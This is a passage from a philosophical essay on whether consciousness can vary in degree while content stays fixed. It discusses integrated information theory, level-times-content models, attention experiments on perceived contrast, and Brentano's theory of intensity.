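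But the two experiences at issue here need to match only in content. The comparison with colour helps Lee less on this point, because two scarves can differ in hue and match exactly in saturation and brightness. If awareness and content are different aspects of experience, it is unclear why two experiences couldn't differ only in awareness.

Whether degrees of awareness at fixed content are possible depends on why other differences always accompany them. Those differences may be effects of greater awareness. A reader who is more aware of the letter may therefore look at it for longer, pick up more detail and remember it better. Similarly, warming the air in a balloon makes it expand, but the air in a rigid can gets warmer without expanding. If greater awareness brings finer detail in this way, then degrees at fixed content are possible, and we just haven't found a case where awareness increases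 without the other differences. On this reading, Lee gives up only the hope of isolating such degrees.

The differences may instead follow from what a degree of consciousness *is*. Even then, they needn't be differences in content. A heavier brick must have either a greater volume or a greater density than a lighter one, so no two bricks differ in mass alone. Mass can still vary at a fixed volume, provided that density varies with it. In the same way, greater awareness of the R might have to bring some other difference without having to change how the R looks. The theories disagree about what that difference would be:

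| What greater awareness of the R consists in | What has to change with it | Are there degrees at fixed content? |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger awareness of one's own seeing | The reader's relation to her own experience | Yes |
| More attention to the letter | How she distributes attention, and perhaps how the letter looks | Only if attention can leave the look unchanged |
| Wider availability in a workspace | What she could do with the letter | Yes, but not if her capacities are fixed too |
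| Stronger acquaintance | Perhaps nothing else | Yes |
| More information about the letter | The amount of detail | No |

Someone who accepts the last row can give Lee's reply unchanged. She believes in degrees of consciousness and thinks critics are wrong to demand a minimal pair, but she must still say that our two readers are equally conscious of the R. So the reply defends degrees of consciousness in general but leaves open whether they exist at fixed content, which depends on which theory of awareness is true.

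The reply also gives up the obvious kind of evidence, a minimal pair. A believer in haunted houses could likewise excuse the lack of such evidence by saying that ghosts always come with draughts and creaking floors. Lee can fairly answer that scientists often measure things they can't isolate. They could compare pairs of experiences whose contents differ by smaller and smaller amounts, and each time measure the gap in how strongly people say the letter strikes them. Suppose that for gaps in detail of 3, 2 and 1, on some agreed scale, the gaps in strength are 6, 4 and 2. The trend points to no difference in strength when the contents match. If the gaps in strength are 8, 6 and 4, it points to a remaining difference of 2, which detail can't explain. This method doesn't need two experiences with exactly the same content, but it assumes that the trend continues in a straight line, and the line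 could still bend towards zero once the gap in detail falls below 1.

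## Theories that measure an amount of consciousness

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, gives a formula for calculating how much consciousness a system has. It assigns each conscious system this number and a structure that determines what the system's experience is like. If two readers could have the same structure but different numbers, IIT would give a precise sense in which one could be more conscious of the R than the other.

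### From causes and effects to a number

In the version called IIT 4.0, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, start from features they think every experience must have. For example, an experience is a single whole, and it has parts that stand in relations to one another. They then ask what a physical system would have to be like to have these features. Their answer concerns how the system's units, such as neurons or logic gates, affect one another:

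1. Take a set of units in its current state, and work out how strongly that state constrains the set's own previous and next states.
2. Replace some of the connections between its parts with random noise, and see how much of the constraint disappears. The loss at the weakest division, allowing for how many connections it cuts, is the *system integrated information*, *φ*(s).
3. Compare the set with every other set that overlaps it. Only the set with the highest *φ*(s) is conscious.
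4. Within that set, find every group of units that constrains the past and future as a group. Each such group, with its cause and effect, is a *distinction*.
5. Find where distinctions constrain the same units to be in the same states. These overlaps are *relations*.

For effects, the loss in the second step is

*φ* = *p* × log₂(*p* / *p*′),

where *p* is the probability that the current state gives to the next state it specifies, and *p*′ is that probability after the cut. If cutting the connections lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.4, the loss is 0.8 × log₂ 2 = 0.8. There is a matching formula for causes, and *φ*(s) is the smaller of the two results. A distinction gets its own value, *φ*(d), in much the same way.

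The value of a relation depends on the distinctions it connects. Divide each distinction's value by the number of units its cause and effect cover, take the smallest result, and multiply it by the number of units the distinctions share. For example, suppose one distinction is worth 0.6 and covers two units, another is worth 0.4 and covers four, and they share two units. The smallest value per unit is 0.1, so the relation is worth 0.2. The quantity of consciousness, Φ, is the sum of all these values:

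Φ = Σ *φ*(d) + Σ *φ*(r).

If these two distinctions and the relation between them were the whole structure, Φ would be 1.2.

*φ*(s) determines which set of units is conscious, and Φ determines how much consciousness it has. Albantakis and colleagues compare three simple machines that count coins in a tollbooth. All three behave identically. Two of them have a *φ*(s) of 2, but one of these has a Φ of 21.01 and the other 3.64. The third splits into two smaller systems. The first two machines also have different distinctions and relations, so they don't differ only in their amount of consciousness.

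### Scaling the structure

Strictly speaking, under IIT two systems can't have the same quality of experience but different quantities. Albantakis and colleagues include each *φ* value in the definition of the distinction or relation it belongs to, and define Φ as the sum of these values. Two systems with the same structure therefore have the same Φ.

Φ is the sum of the values of a system's distinctions and relations. Two systems could have the same distinctions and relations while every value in one was a fixed multiple of the corresponding value in the other. A relation's value is proportional to the values of its distinctions, so halving every distinction's value would halve Φ.

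This can happen in a ring of six units, one of the networks that Albantakis and colleagues analyse, where each unit copies the state of the one before it. Suppose each copy is correct with probability *p*. If we cut a connection, the chance of a match falls to a half, so each unit has a distinction worth *p* log₂(2*p*). With one unit on and the others off, as in their example, there are also four relations, each worth half as much as a distinction. Φ is therefore eight times the value of one distinction.

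| Reliability of each copy | Value of one distinction | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| 98.2% | 0.956 | 7.65 |
| 90% | 0.763 | 6.11 |
| 75% | 0.439 | 3.51 |

The first row matches the published result, and the others are calculated with the same formulas for noisier rings. When reliability falls from 98.2% to 75%, the ring keeps the same six distinctions and four relations, over the same units in the same states, but every value falls by 54%. This resembles the case in the first section where doubling every weight changed only vividness.

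The theory implies that the noisy ring and the reliable one have experiences that differ in quality. According to the theory, how an experience feels corresponds one to one with the structure of its distinctions and relations, including their values. But "quality" here covers everything about what an experience is like, which is broader than content as we have been using the word. The rings' experiences could still present the same things in the same detail and differ only in how strongly they do so.

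Whether they do depends on what a *φ* value corresponds to in experience. *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) defines a content of experience as a part of the whole structure. If the values belong to that part, changing them changes the content. But IIT's best-developed explanation of a particular kind of experience relies on the pattern of the structure. Andrew Haun and Tononi argue that visual space feels extended because groups of units in a grid overlap in the same way as regions of the visual field. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues say in *Integrated information theory* (2026) that this explanation doesn't require calculating Φ. If the pattern alone fixes which regions a person sees, the values could determine how strongly she sees them. IIT would then allow degrees of consciousness at fixed content.

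Even so, such degrees would be a small part of what Φ measures. However reliable the six-unit ring becomes, its Φ can't exceed 8. Albantakis and colleagues describe another lattice of six units, with more varied connections, whose Φ is 6,747 because it has 24 distinctions and more than 600,000 relations. Their average value is about 0.01, compared with about 0.77 in the reliable ring. Φ therefore combines how much there is in an experience with how strong each part is, and here the first matters far more. This fits how Albantakis and colleagues describe quality and quantity, as "the nature and amount of intrinsic content". They seem to mean that a system with a higher Φ has more in its experience, not that it is more aware of the same things.

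A later revision changes which systems count as conscious. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) explains that the revision limits intrinsic information to the smaller of two factors, differentiation and specification, so *φ*(s) can be zero in a fully deterministic system. On this version, a ring that copied perfectly might not be conscious at all, although the earlier formulas would give it the highest possible score for a ring of its size. The revision makes reliability a less straightforward way to increase consciousness, but it gives no reason to think that the quantity of consciousness can vary independently of structure.

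### Pautz's questions

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a flat grid of simple logic gates can have as high a Φ as you like if it is large enough, so a big enough grid would have a higher Φ than a human brain. Many people take this to refute integrated information theory. The philosopher Adam Pautz has a different worry. In *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?* (2015), he says that he doesn't know what it would mean for a grid to have ten times as much consciousness as he has when fully awake, so he can't judge whether the prediction is false.

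Pautz (2019), in *What is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness?*, turns this worry into three questions. Which feature of experience is its "level"? Does it make sense to say that one level is twice another? And does the level have an upper limit? Φ answers the last two, since a system can have twice the Φ of another and there is no maximum. The first is much harder, because experiences vary in several ways and none of them seems to fit:

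| What "level" might mean | Pautz's reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Intensity, as in a rock concert against a faint noise | Tononi says that someone staring at a blank wall can be highly conscious |
| Complexity, as in a Paris street against a smell of mint | The blank wall has simple content too |
| Determinacy, or how specific the content is | It has a maximum, and Φ doesn't |
| Access, or how much of the content the person can use | It has a maximum, and the grid has no cognitive system at all |
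| Repertoire, or how many different experiences the system could have | Drowsy people have the same repertoire but supposedly a lower level |

One candidate measure is a system's repertoire, the number of states it can discriminate, because Tononi once wrote that consciousness increases with this number. Suppose a woman looking at a white screen loses her sense of smell without noticing. Her repertoire shrinks, so by this measure she becomes less conscious even though what it is like to be her stays the same, which Lee's difference criterion rules out.

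Tononi and Koch (2015) say that consciousness can wane when people become drowsy or intoxicated. Pautz replies that a drowsy person's senses still work, so she can presumably have all the experiences of colour and smell that anyone else can. She may do less with them, but that is a reduction in access. Hohwy would say the same of our drowsy reader, whose case is much like this one. Defenders of IIT therefore need to say what else has decreased.

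They could say that we can't describe the missing feature because we have never known it to vary, just as a species that only ever saw one shade of red might have no idea that there could be other colours. Pautz points out that Tononi and Koch can't use this reply, because they say that our own level of consciousness does vary. Anyone who has dozed off should then have some acquaintance with the difference.

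Complexity seems to me a better candidate than Pautz allows, at least for IIT 4.0. A person looking at a blank wall sees a large expanse in which every region overlaps or borders others, and on Haun and Tononi's account, each region contributes to the structure of the experience. So the experience could contain a great deal in the theory's sense, and "ten times as much" would mean ten times the total value of its distinctions and relations. That defines the phrase, but we still can't check the claim against experience, because nobody can tell by looking at a wall how many distinctions her experience contains, let alone the value of each.

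Pautz also argues that the theory can't explain one tone sounding twice as loud as another. Φ doesn't double when loudness doubles, and neither does anything else he can identify in the theory. A defender could suggest that the values double in the part of the structure that corresponds to the tone, just as all the values in a ring can double. But she would have to show that these values follow loudness rather than how clearly someone hears the tone or how hard it is to ignore.

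### A reply on behalf of the theory

Barrett and colleagues, who did not develop the theory, respond to the grid by denying that a high Φ means more consciousness. They suggest describing the overall condition of a person or system with several quantities the theory already provides. These could include the average Φ over a period (as a measure of intensity), how much the contents change over time, and how complex the structure is. An inactive grid would score highly only on the first. Its state never changes, so it has only one experience, which is of an empty space.

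This makes the grid much less alarming. Albantakis and colleagues already accept that an inactive system can experience empty space, and an experience of a very large empty space is easier to believe in than a mind far greater than our own. But change over time can't help us compare two people who each glance at a letter for a moment. And if average Φ measures intensity, a big grid has an extraordinarily intense experience of empty space. Its Φ is high because it has so many parts, which is a poor reason to call its experience intense. Averaging the values *within* a structure would be closer to what we mean by vividness, although the small ring above would score higher than the lattice on that measure.

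Barrett and colleagues grant Pautz's main point, since they say it isn't well defined which aspect of experience Φ captures. *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (2019) treats the quantity in an earlier version of IIT as intensity, but likewise observes that the theory's main papers say little about what the term means.

Nobody could settle the matter by calculating Φ for our two readers. The formulas require a system whose next state depends only on its present state, and Barrett and colleagues argue that brains, as scientists usually model them, aren't like this. Researchers measure proxies instead. The most successful is the *perturbational complexity index*, which measures how varied the brain's electrical response is to a magnetic pulse. The index is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakeful rest. This makes it useful for assessing patients who can't respond,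 but these states also differ in how much people experience, if they experience anything, so comparing them doesn't hold content fixed.

### Multiplying level by content

A much simpler proposal treats level and content as separate factors from the start. Bachmann and Hudetz (2014), in *It is time to combine the two main traditions in the research*, propose that

*C* = *L* × *D*,

where *C* is consciousness, *L* is the level of activity in the systems that regulate the brain's overall state, and *D* is the "data", or the contents that the brain's more specialised systems represent. If either factor is zero, there is no consciousness. A sleeper's brain still receives sounds, for instance, but without enough *L* she doesn't hear them.

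Unlike Φ, *L* isn't calculated from the content. If *D* is 6 for both readers, and *L* is 1 for the alert reader and 0.5 for the drowsy one, then *C* is 6 for the alert reader and 3 for the drowsy one. These numbers are illustrative, since Bachmann and Hudetz give no units for either factor. Taken literally, their formula allows the degree of consciousness to differ while the content stays the same.

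They also suggest how the brain might combine the two factors. Certain large cells in the cortex, called layer-5 pyramidal neurons, receive signals about a stimulus near the cell body and regulating signals at the far end of a long branch. If both arrive at about the same time, the cell produces a burst of activity that neither would normally cause alone. Anaesthetics act directly on the electrical events in the branch, so an anaesthetic could plausibly reduce *L* without first removing the information about the stimulus.

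Several findings support the idea that *L* and *D* are distinct. During sleep or sedation, the brain's earliest responses to a stimulus are about the same as in waking or stronger, but a later response called N1, which Bachmann and Hudetz associate with *L*, is much weaker. They cite a study by Yasuda and colleagues (2011) in which N1 decreased as people lost consciousness while falling asleep. In people who are already awake, a magnetic pulse produces a stronger N1 after caffeine than after a placebo. This is closer to the difference between our readers, but a stronger response to a pulse doesn't show whether anything seemed more vivid.

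Experiments on patients with electrodes implanted to treat Parkinson's disease come closer to measuring experience. The patients tried to identify two images that appeared in the same place less than a tenth of a second apart, so that each interfered with the other. Stimulating the thalamic parts of the *L* system beforehand made them more aware of the same images. But a patient who can identify an image she would otherwise have missed is probably seeing more of it. The experiments therefore show that *L* can affect what people see, but not that it can affect awareness while what they see stays the same.

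Reports from sedated patients have a similar problem. Bachmann and Hudetz say that patients typically place their experiences on a scale from vague, fragmented and poorly differentiated to clear, vivid and stable. Fragmentation and poor differentiation are changes in content. A patient who moves down the scale may have less *L*, less *D* or both, and her report doesn't show which.

Multiplying *L* by *D* also goes beyond the evidence. The findings suggest that consciousness requires both factors, but many formulas give zero when either factor is zero. If *C* were the smaller of *L* and *D*, for example, raising *L* would make no difference once it exceeded *D*. To justify multiplying them, experimenters would have to show that *L* still affects *C* when both factors are high.

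Bachmann and Hudetz acknowledge that there is little direct evidence for their formula, and propose an experiment that could provide some. Researchers would give people increasing doses of an anaesthetic while keeping their performance on a task the same, and ask them to rate their experiences. If people reported fainter experiences as the dose rose but performed equally well, *L* might be falling while *D* stayed roughly constant. But Bachmann and Hudetz expect *L* and *D* to fall together as anaesthesia deepens, so small doses might change *L* too little for anyone to notice, and larger ones might make it impossible to keep performance the same.

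## Whether attention changes an experience without changing its content

An anaesthetic changes many things in the brain at once. Attention is much easier to change by itself, since a reader can shift it from the R to the hum of the lamp and back without moving her eyes. The early twentieth-century psychologist Edward Titchener thought that such shifts alter the *clearness* of a sensation, which he counted among its basic attributes and distinguished from its intensity. Clearness here means something like prominence, not sharpness of detail. On this view, a distant footstep can be faint but clear to someone listening for it, while someone absorbed in a novel may hear loud traffic only obscurely. If Titchener was right, attending to the R could change a reader's experience while the letter went on looking the same.

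But attention might also change how the letter looks. In *Can Representationism Explain How Attention Affects Appearances?*, Watzl traces this dispute to two nineteenth-century psychologists. Gustav Fechner held that the beat of a pendulum clock sounds no louder however hard we attend to it. William James thought that when we listen for one note in a chord, that note probably sounds a little louder.

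### The contrast experiment

Carrasco, Ling and Read (2004) tested the question in vision, using small striped patches that differed in *contrast*, which is the difference in brightness between the brightest and darkest parts of the stripes divided by the sum of the two brightnesses. A patch at 0% contrast is plain grey. At 22%, its brightest parts are 22% brighter than the average and its darkest parts are 22% darker.

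Observers stared at a central point. A black dot, the cue, flashed for 67 milliseconds on the left, on the right or at the centre. After a further 53 milliseconds, two patches appeared for 40 milliseconds, one on each side. A sudden dot draws attention whether or not we want it to, and the sequence was too quick for observers to move their eyes. The dot's position did not predict which patch had more contrast, and the experimenters told observers so. Observers reported which way the patch that seemed to have more contrast leaned. This made them think about tilt, while the experimenters could infer from their answers which patch looked higher in contrast.

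The experimenters held one patch at a fixed contrast and varied the other to find the point at which observers chose each equally often. With the dot at the centre, patches of equal contrast looked equal, but a patch with the dot beside it needed less contrast to match the other. A cued patch at 3.5% contrast looked like an uncued one at 6%, and a cued patch at 6% looked like an uncued one at 8.5%. In a second experiment with higher-contrast patches, 16% looked like 22%, and 22% looked like 28%. Sixteen people took part in each experiment, 13 of whom didn't know its purpose.

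Carrasco and her colleagues ran two kinds of control to rule out the possibility that observers simply favoured the side with the dot. When they lengthened the gap between the dot and the patches to half a second, by which time this kind of attention has faded, the effect disappeared. When they asked which patch looked *lower* in contrast, observers chose the cued one less often, although this bias would have made them choose it more.

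Prinzmetal, Long and Leonhardt replicated the original result but suggested that a subtler bias explained it. When patches are barely visible, they proposed, a dot leads people to believe something was beside it. This bias could survive the second control, because someone who thinks she saw only the cued patch will name the other as the fainter one. In their experiments, a dot that came after the patches had the same effect as one that came before. In a detection task, the dot made people more willing to say they had seen something but didn't improve their d-prime, which measures how well they could tell a patch from no patch.

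A guessing bias should matter only when patches are hard to see. Prinzmetal and his colleagues report that the effect vanished at higher contrasts, but Carrasco and colleagues found it at 22%, where both patches are plainly visible. These results conflict, but *Attention and Mental Paint* (Block 2010) cites an experiment that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of contrast. It uses the *tilt after-effect*. If you stare at tilted stripes for a minute, upright stripes then seem to lean the other way. Within limits, the illusion is larger and lasts longer when the first stripes had more contrast. Ling and Carrasco (2006) found that attending to stripes of 70% contrast strengthened the after-effect as much as adding 11 to 14 points of contrast would, which a guessing bias can't easily explain.

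The after-effect shows that attention acts on perception, but an effect on perception might be partly unconscious. Block thinks readers can settle this by looking at a printed pair of patches and shifting their attention between them. Treue (2004) says that looking at this kind of figure can't reveal the effect, because comparing two patches makes us attend equally to both. James remarked that the intensification attention brings never seems to lead us astray. We apparently discount it, which should make us cautious about introspection here. Block agrees that the change doesn't look like a change in the patch.

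### Is either look an illusion?

Suppose, then, that the effect is real and conscious. A strict representationalist has an obvious explanation, which is that attention makes the experience represent a higher contrast. Block argues that this won't do:

1. A patch of 22% contrast looks different when a person attends to it and when she attends to the central point.
2. If represented contrast explains the difference, the two experiences represent different contrasts.
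3. The patch has only one contrast, so the experiences can't both be accurate.
4. But neither experience is an illusion.
5. So represented contrast doesn't explain the difference.

The argument depends almost entirely on its fourth step, which Block supports by asking how much attention accurate perception needs. If it needed all of a person's attention, nobody talking on the phone would see anything accurately, and if it needed none, we would see a patch best by concentrating on something else. Any level in between seems arbitrary. Brain scans show attention strengthening some responses and suppressing others across large, irregular parts of the visual field, so we can't say that things look right inside a spotlight of attention and wrong outside it.

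Block compares contrast with loudness. How loud a sound seems depends on its pitch and duration as well as its physical intensity, so equally intense sounds can differ in loudness without either being misheard. He thinks a single contrast can likewise look more than one way without any error.

The argument concludes that both experiences are accurate because we have no reason to prefer either, but this doesn't follow. If two clocks disagree by five minutes and we can't tell which is better, we can't conclude that both are right. Watzl notes that Block must mean the stronger claim that nothing about the two levels of attention *could* make one experience accurate and the other not. Even then, both experiences could be inaccurate.

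Watzl thinks that attention makes experience slightly inaccurate. He argues that perception serves to represent things accurately, while attention serves to make those representations useful. Exaggerating the contrast of whatever matters at the moment is useful but slightly inaccurate. An experience would be fully accurate only if usefulness had no influence on it, which might be roughly the case when attention is evenly spread. This implies that we nearly always see contrast slightly wrongly. That is easier to accept than it sounds, because the errors are small and hardly anyone has beliefs about contrast precise enough to distinguish 28% from 22%.

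Other replies question whether representationalists have a special problem. *Against Block on Attention and Mental Paint* (Hine 2020) argues that the same dilemma arises for anyone who accepts that attention alters appearances. In discussing selective attention, Block grants that when someone looks at overlaid pictures of a face and a house and attends to the face, a representationalist can explain the change by saying that her experience now represents different features. Hine argues that conceding this kind of case also gives the representationalist a plausible answer about contrast.

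### Ranges and manners of representing

A representationalist can also reject the third step. Perhaps experience never represents an exact contrast, only a range. Block considers the suggestion that a 22% patch looks to be between 22% and 34% when attended, and between 16% and 28% when less attended. The contents differ, but both ranges include the true value.

This works only if the ranges are wide enough. If both ranges have width *w* and attention shifts them by *s*, they overlap only when *w* is at least as large as *s*. Here are Block's example and two of Watzl's, all with a shift of 6 points:

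| Range with attention | Range with less attention | Width | True contrasts that fit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–34% | 16–28% | 12 | 22–28% |
| 21–29% | 15–23% | 8 | 21–23% |
| 24–28% | 18–22% | 4 | None |

Watzl says nobody yet knows which row is closest to the truth. If the after-effect reflects how things look, the range for a 70% patch would have to be at least 11 to 14 points wide.

Block objects that ranges this wide should make patches look fuzzy or indefinite, and they don't. He adds that people can detect differences of about 2 points at these contrasts, so a 12-point range includes several distinguishable looks. The philosopher James Stazicker answers the first objection with the example of a distant object that looks between one and two metres tall. The object doesn't look fuzzy, even though it doesn't look any more exact height. A similar example weakens the second objection.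 We can often see that one distant tree is slightly taller than another without seeing how tall either is, so precise comparisons don't require equally precise contents.

The other option is to say that content stays the same and attention changes the *manner* of representing. The same contrast would then be represented more attentively. Block replies that an attended patch looks higher in contrast, just as attended objects look bigger or faster, and that representing the contrast "more attentively" doesn't explain why the change takes that form.

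His own proposal nevertheless includes something like a manner. It says that an experience of a patch has a range of contrasts as its content, a phenomenal character that presents this range, and a component that registers where attention is. The range doesn't fix the phenomenal character, and this is what he means by "mental paint". But he says he hasn't produced two experiences with the same content and different characters. The contents in his main example differ because attention moves the range.

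The experiment therefore doesn't supply the minimal pair we have been looking for. If attention raises the represented contrast, whether that is a single value or a range, it changes the content of the experience. This is true on Watzl's diagnosis, Stazicker's diagnosis and Block's final view.

### Matching the look

If attention makes a patch at 22% contrast look like an unattended one at 28%, a better use of these results is to compare those two experiences. The unattended patch's higher physical contrast makes up for the missing attention, so the patches look equal in contrast even though the observer attends to only one. If the experiences still differ, the difference can't be in apparent contrast.

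Besides matching contrast, an experimenter would have to compensate for each of attention's other effects. Attention also increases the apparent size of objects, density of stripes, speed of movement and saturation of colours, and it improves spatial resolution, though it doesn't seem to affect hue. The patches would also be hard to compare for the reason Treue gives, which is that an observer who compares them carefully will attend to both. Block thinks some difference would remain, and that it might be visual, but he doesn't claim to know what it is.

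Watzl's account suggests that attention can change an experience without changing its content. In the post *How attention shapes consciousness*, he distinguishes the qualities of an experience's parts from the way the parts fit together. Attention makes some parts central and others peripheral. In *Structures of the Mind*, he gives the example of someone who organises her visual world first around the text she is reading and then around the colour of her window. He says the parts are the same, but their relation has changed. According to a University of Oslo summary of his book, he concludes that this structure can't be reduced to how the world appears.

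Ordinary shifts of attention probably don't leave the parts exactly the same, since attention affects perceived contrast. But Watzl needs only the difference between centre and periphery to remain if the parts did stay the same, as it might with the matched patches.

Block illustrates this with a case from the philosopher David Chalmers. Two tiny red lights shine in the dark, and you shift your attention from one to the other. Your experience changes, although a point of light has very few features for attention to alter. Chalmers suggests that a representationalist could say that the experience represents the attended light more specifically, or that it represents that light as *salient*. On the first suggestion, the change is in granularity. The second is harder to rule out. But salience, unlike colour, isn't a property the light has by itself. A light is salient when it stands out to someone,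 so an experience that represents it as salient would partly represent the observer's own state of mind. A representationalist can accept this, but would lose much of the appeal of explaining experience by how the world seems to be.

If Watzl is right, focus can vary while content stays fixed. That would not by itself make anyone more conscious, because focus is only a matter of how awareness is distributed. Watzl (2014) thinks that being organised into centre and periphery is part of the essence of consciousness, but a field organised around the R has no more of this structure than one organised around the hum. It is also unclear what he should say about a patient whose only remaining experience is a hum, since there is nothing else for the hum to be central to.

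### Lopez's two models

Lopez argues that attention can do more than rearrange experience. Her basic argument is short. Consciousness requires attention, attention comes in degrees, and therefore consciousness comes in degrees. She admits that it isn't valid as it stands, and contrasts two models of how attention and consciousness might be related:

| Attention to the R | Degrees-degrees model | Degrees-dichotomy model |
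|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Minimally conscious of it | Fully conscious of a faint R, or not conscious of it |
| Moderate | More conscious of it | Fully conscious of a less faint R |
| Maximal | Maximally conscious of it | Fully conscious of an R at its most intense |

On both models, people who attend more should give higher ratings when asked how clearly they saw something. Experimenters therefore can't use these ratings to choose between the models, however they vary attention.

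Lopez thinks the argument needs a stronger first premise about how consciousness depends on attention. She doesn't equate the two, so she can't infer the degrees of one directly from the degrees of the other. But if attention merely helped to cause consciousness, the two could be graded differently. She therefore proposes an intermediate relation, in which attention partly constitutes consciousness. *The Integrated Information Theory Needs Attention* (Lopez and Montemayor 2025) also argues for including attention in one of the leading theories of consciousness.

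Even if attention constitutes consciousness, consciousness may not come in degrees just because attention does. A committee is quorate when enough of its members are present, and their presence constitutes the quorum rather than causing it. Attendance comes in degrees, but if the rules require eight members, a meeting of twelve is no more quorate than a meeting of eight. Attention could constitute consciousness in the same way.

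### Unity and selfhood

To strengthen her case, Lopez considers several dimensions along which conscious states vary and argues that attention affects many of them. She accepts that a critic can set aside those that are plainly matters of content, such as perceptual richness, so she turns to two that are less obviously about content.

The first is the *unity* of a person's experience at a time. On Watzl's view of centrality, which Lopez borrows, contents belong together because they have places in one ordering. An animal might have two separate orderings, each with its own centre, perhaps because the halves of its brain share little information. Neither centre would be central for the whole animal. Its experience seems less unified than it would be with a single centre, and with three orderings it would be less unified still. Lopez infers that the single centre involves a higher degree of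 attention than either of the two.

She also draws on Wanja Wiese, who thinks that experiences of *wholeness* come in degrees and that attention affects them. We experience a barking dog, with its look and sound bound together, as more of a whole than the street it stands in. We find it hard to attend to very large wholes, so the entire field of experience is only weakly unified. It would be more unified if we could attend to more at once.

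This gives an awkward result for a reader absorbed in the R. Attention to the letter may bind its parts more tightly, but it does not do this for the rest of the field. Wiese has since objected that a division into centre and periphery tends to separate experiences instead of unifying them. Greater focus on one thing could therefore go with less unity overall. Unity also faces the same problem as focus and concentration, because an experience of a single fading hum has no disunity even though it is about to vanish.

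The second dimension is *selfhood*, or how far a creature is aware of itself as distinct from its surroundings. Lopez points out that the more sophisticated kinds of attention seem to have evolved later, and in creatures with more developed self-awareness. For example, an animal that can turn its attention away from what is stimulating its senses may be better able to sense itself as something that persists.

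Here "more attention" now means something different. Lopez recognises this, noting that attending to something out of the corner of one's eye is a more recent ability than looking straight at it but may involve less processing. She concludes that degrees of attention probably have several dimensions too. Her conclusion is reasonable, but it means the comparison between species gives little support to the claim that a person becomes more conscious of a letter by giving it more of the same kind of attention.

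On Lopez's own account, selfhood is also a poor candidate for a degree of consciousness. When she answers the argument that consciousness requires a point of view, she mentions reports of meditators and others whose experience apparently has no division between self and world. If such experiences exist, self-awareness can fall to zero while consciousness continues, so self-awareness fails Lee's threshold criterion. In ordinary cases, a reader who becomes more aware of herself is also aware of something extra, so the content of her experience has changed.

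### How much the correlations prove

Lopez argues that the more dimensions of experience we find that vary with attention, the harder it is to believe that consciousness itself doesn't. This argument has some force, because a property that affects nearly every aspect of experience is likely to be close to what makes it experience. But many graded features can vary together without the thing that has them being graded. For example, height and age vary together in trees, but being a tree isn't a matter of degree.

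A correlation supports one model over the other only if it is more likely on that model. Suppose each new correlation has a probability of 0.9 on both the degrees-degrees model and the degrees-dichotomy model. Ten correlations then don't change the odds. If the probability is only 0.8 on the degrees-dichotomy model, ten independent correlations multiply the odds in favor of the degrees-degrees model by (0.9/0.8)¹⁰, or about 3.2. But the correlations are unlikely to be independent, since the same mechanisms of attention probably produce several of them. It is also hard to see why correlations should be any less likely on the degrees-dichotomy model, because on that model attention already alters the features of conscious experience.

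Lopez's final, more modest claim is that consciousness may be all or none but have a graded basis, as in Lee's example of mass. She thinks that scientists who ask whether consciousness arises gradually are really asking about this basis, and they may well be. But a quorum also has a graded basis, the number of members present, and unlike with mass, more of that basis doesn't mean more of a quorum. Whether consciousness is more like mass or a quorum depends on which theory of consciousness is correct, as Lee says of the whole question.

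The matched patches would be a more direct test than a longer list of dimensions. On the degrees-dichotomy model, attention changes the intensity of what people see, so if extra contrast makes up for missing attention, the two experiences should not differ, except perhaps in their place in the field. The degrees-degrees model predicts that observers are still more conscious of the attended patch. An experimenter could draw attention to one of two patches with a brief cue, as Carrasco and her colleagues did, set their contrasts so that they look equal, and ask which patch struck the observer more. Observers who consistently chose the cued patch would be reporting something other than apparent contrast, though Watzl could say it was the patch's centrality.

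## Whether focus can increase without finer detail

Two patches that match in apparent contrast might still differ in detail, because people usually see finer detail in whatever they attend to. Likewise, if the drowsy reader splashes his face with water, the R may strike him more, but he will probably also notice that the edge of its leg is rough. Greater strength might be finer detail of some kind, as the heat of a gas is the motion of its molecules, and then degrees of consciousness at fixed content would be impossible. Or strength and detail might be separate things that tend to increase together, as height and weight do in children, in which case one could increase without the other.

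### Brentano's chessboard

Franz Brentano, a nineteenth-century German philosopher and psychologist, tried to reduce the strength of a sensation to its fine structure. The loudness of a sound, like the warmth of Kant's stone, doesn't seem to be made of parts, so it is hard to say what would make one sound twice as loud as another. To solve this measurement problem, Brentano proposed in an 1896 lecture that intensity does have parts.

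As Massin explains in *Brentano on Sensations and Sensory Qualities*, Brentano compared the field of each sense to a chessboard whose squares are too small to perceive one by one. A quality fills some squares and leaves others empty, and the more squares it fills, the more intense it is. A loud note that fills 80 of every 100 squares is four times as intense as a soft note that fills 20. The soft note doesn't sound patchy, because the listener can't pick out the gaps. According to Seron (2011), in *The Fechner-Brentano Controversy on the Measurement of Sensation*, Brentano concluded that if differences in intensity are always spatial differences, we can do without intensity as a separate feature of sensations.

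Density isn't quite the same as granularity, since an artist who draws with dots can darken an area by adding more dots without using a finer pen. But on Brentano's theory, a loud note still presents more than a soft one, at a scale too small to notice. He also held that a sensation always has the same intensity as what it presents, so two sensations with the same content can't differ in intensity.

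Brentano argued that sight has no empty places, because an empty place in the visual field would look black, and black is a colour. Hearing can have them, because silence isn't a sound. He accepted that visual sensations therefore never differ in intensity. On his view, neither of our two readers could see the R more intensely than the other.

The weakness of Brentano's theory is the gaps it posits in experience. If a listener can't notice them, it is unclear why they belong to what she hears rather than to the mechanism that produces her hearing. A critic could accept that fewer cells respond to a soft note and still say that the experience is simply weaker, with no gaps in it. Brentano also suggested measuring intensity by time, since the more intense of two sensations fading at the same speed takes longer to vanish. But we can't tell whether they fade at the same speed unless we can already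 compare amounts of intensity.

Brentano's earlier argument against Fechner is more useful. Fechner had treated every just noticeable increase in a sensation as an equal increase, and Brentano objected in 1874 that such increases are only *equally noticeable*. Fechner called the distinction incomprehensible, but Brentano replied that Fechner needed it himself to claim that attention leaves loudness unchanged. If Brentano was right, a reader who starts to notice smaller differences in the R need not be having a stronger experience of it.

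### Attention and determinacy

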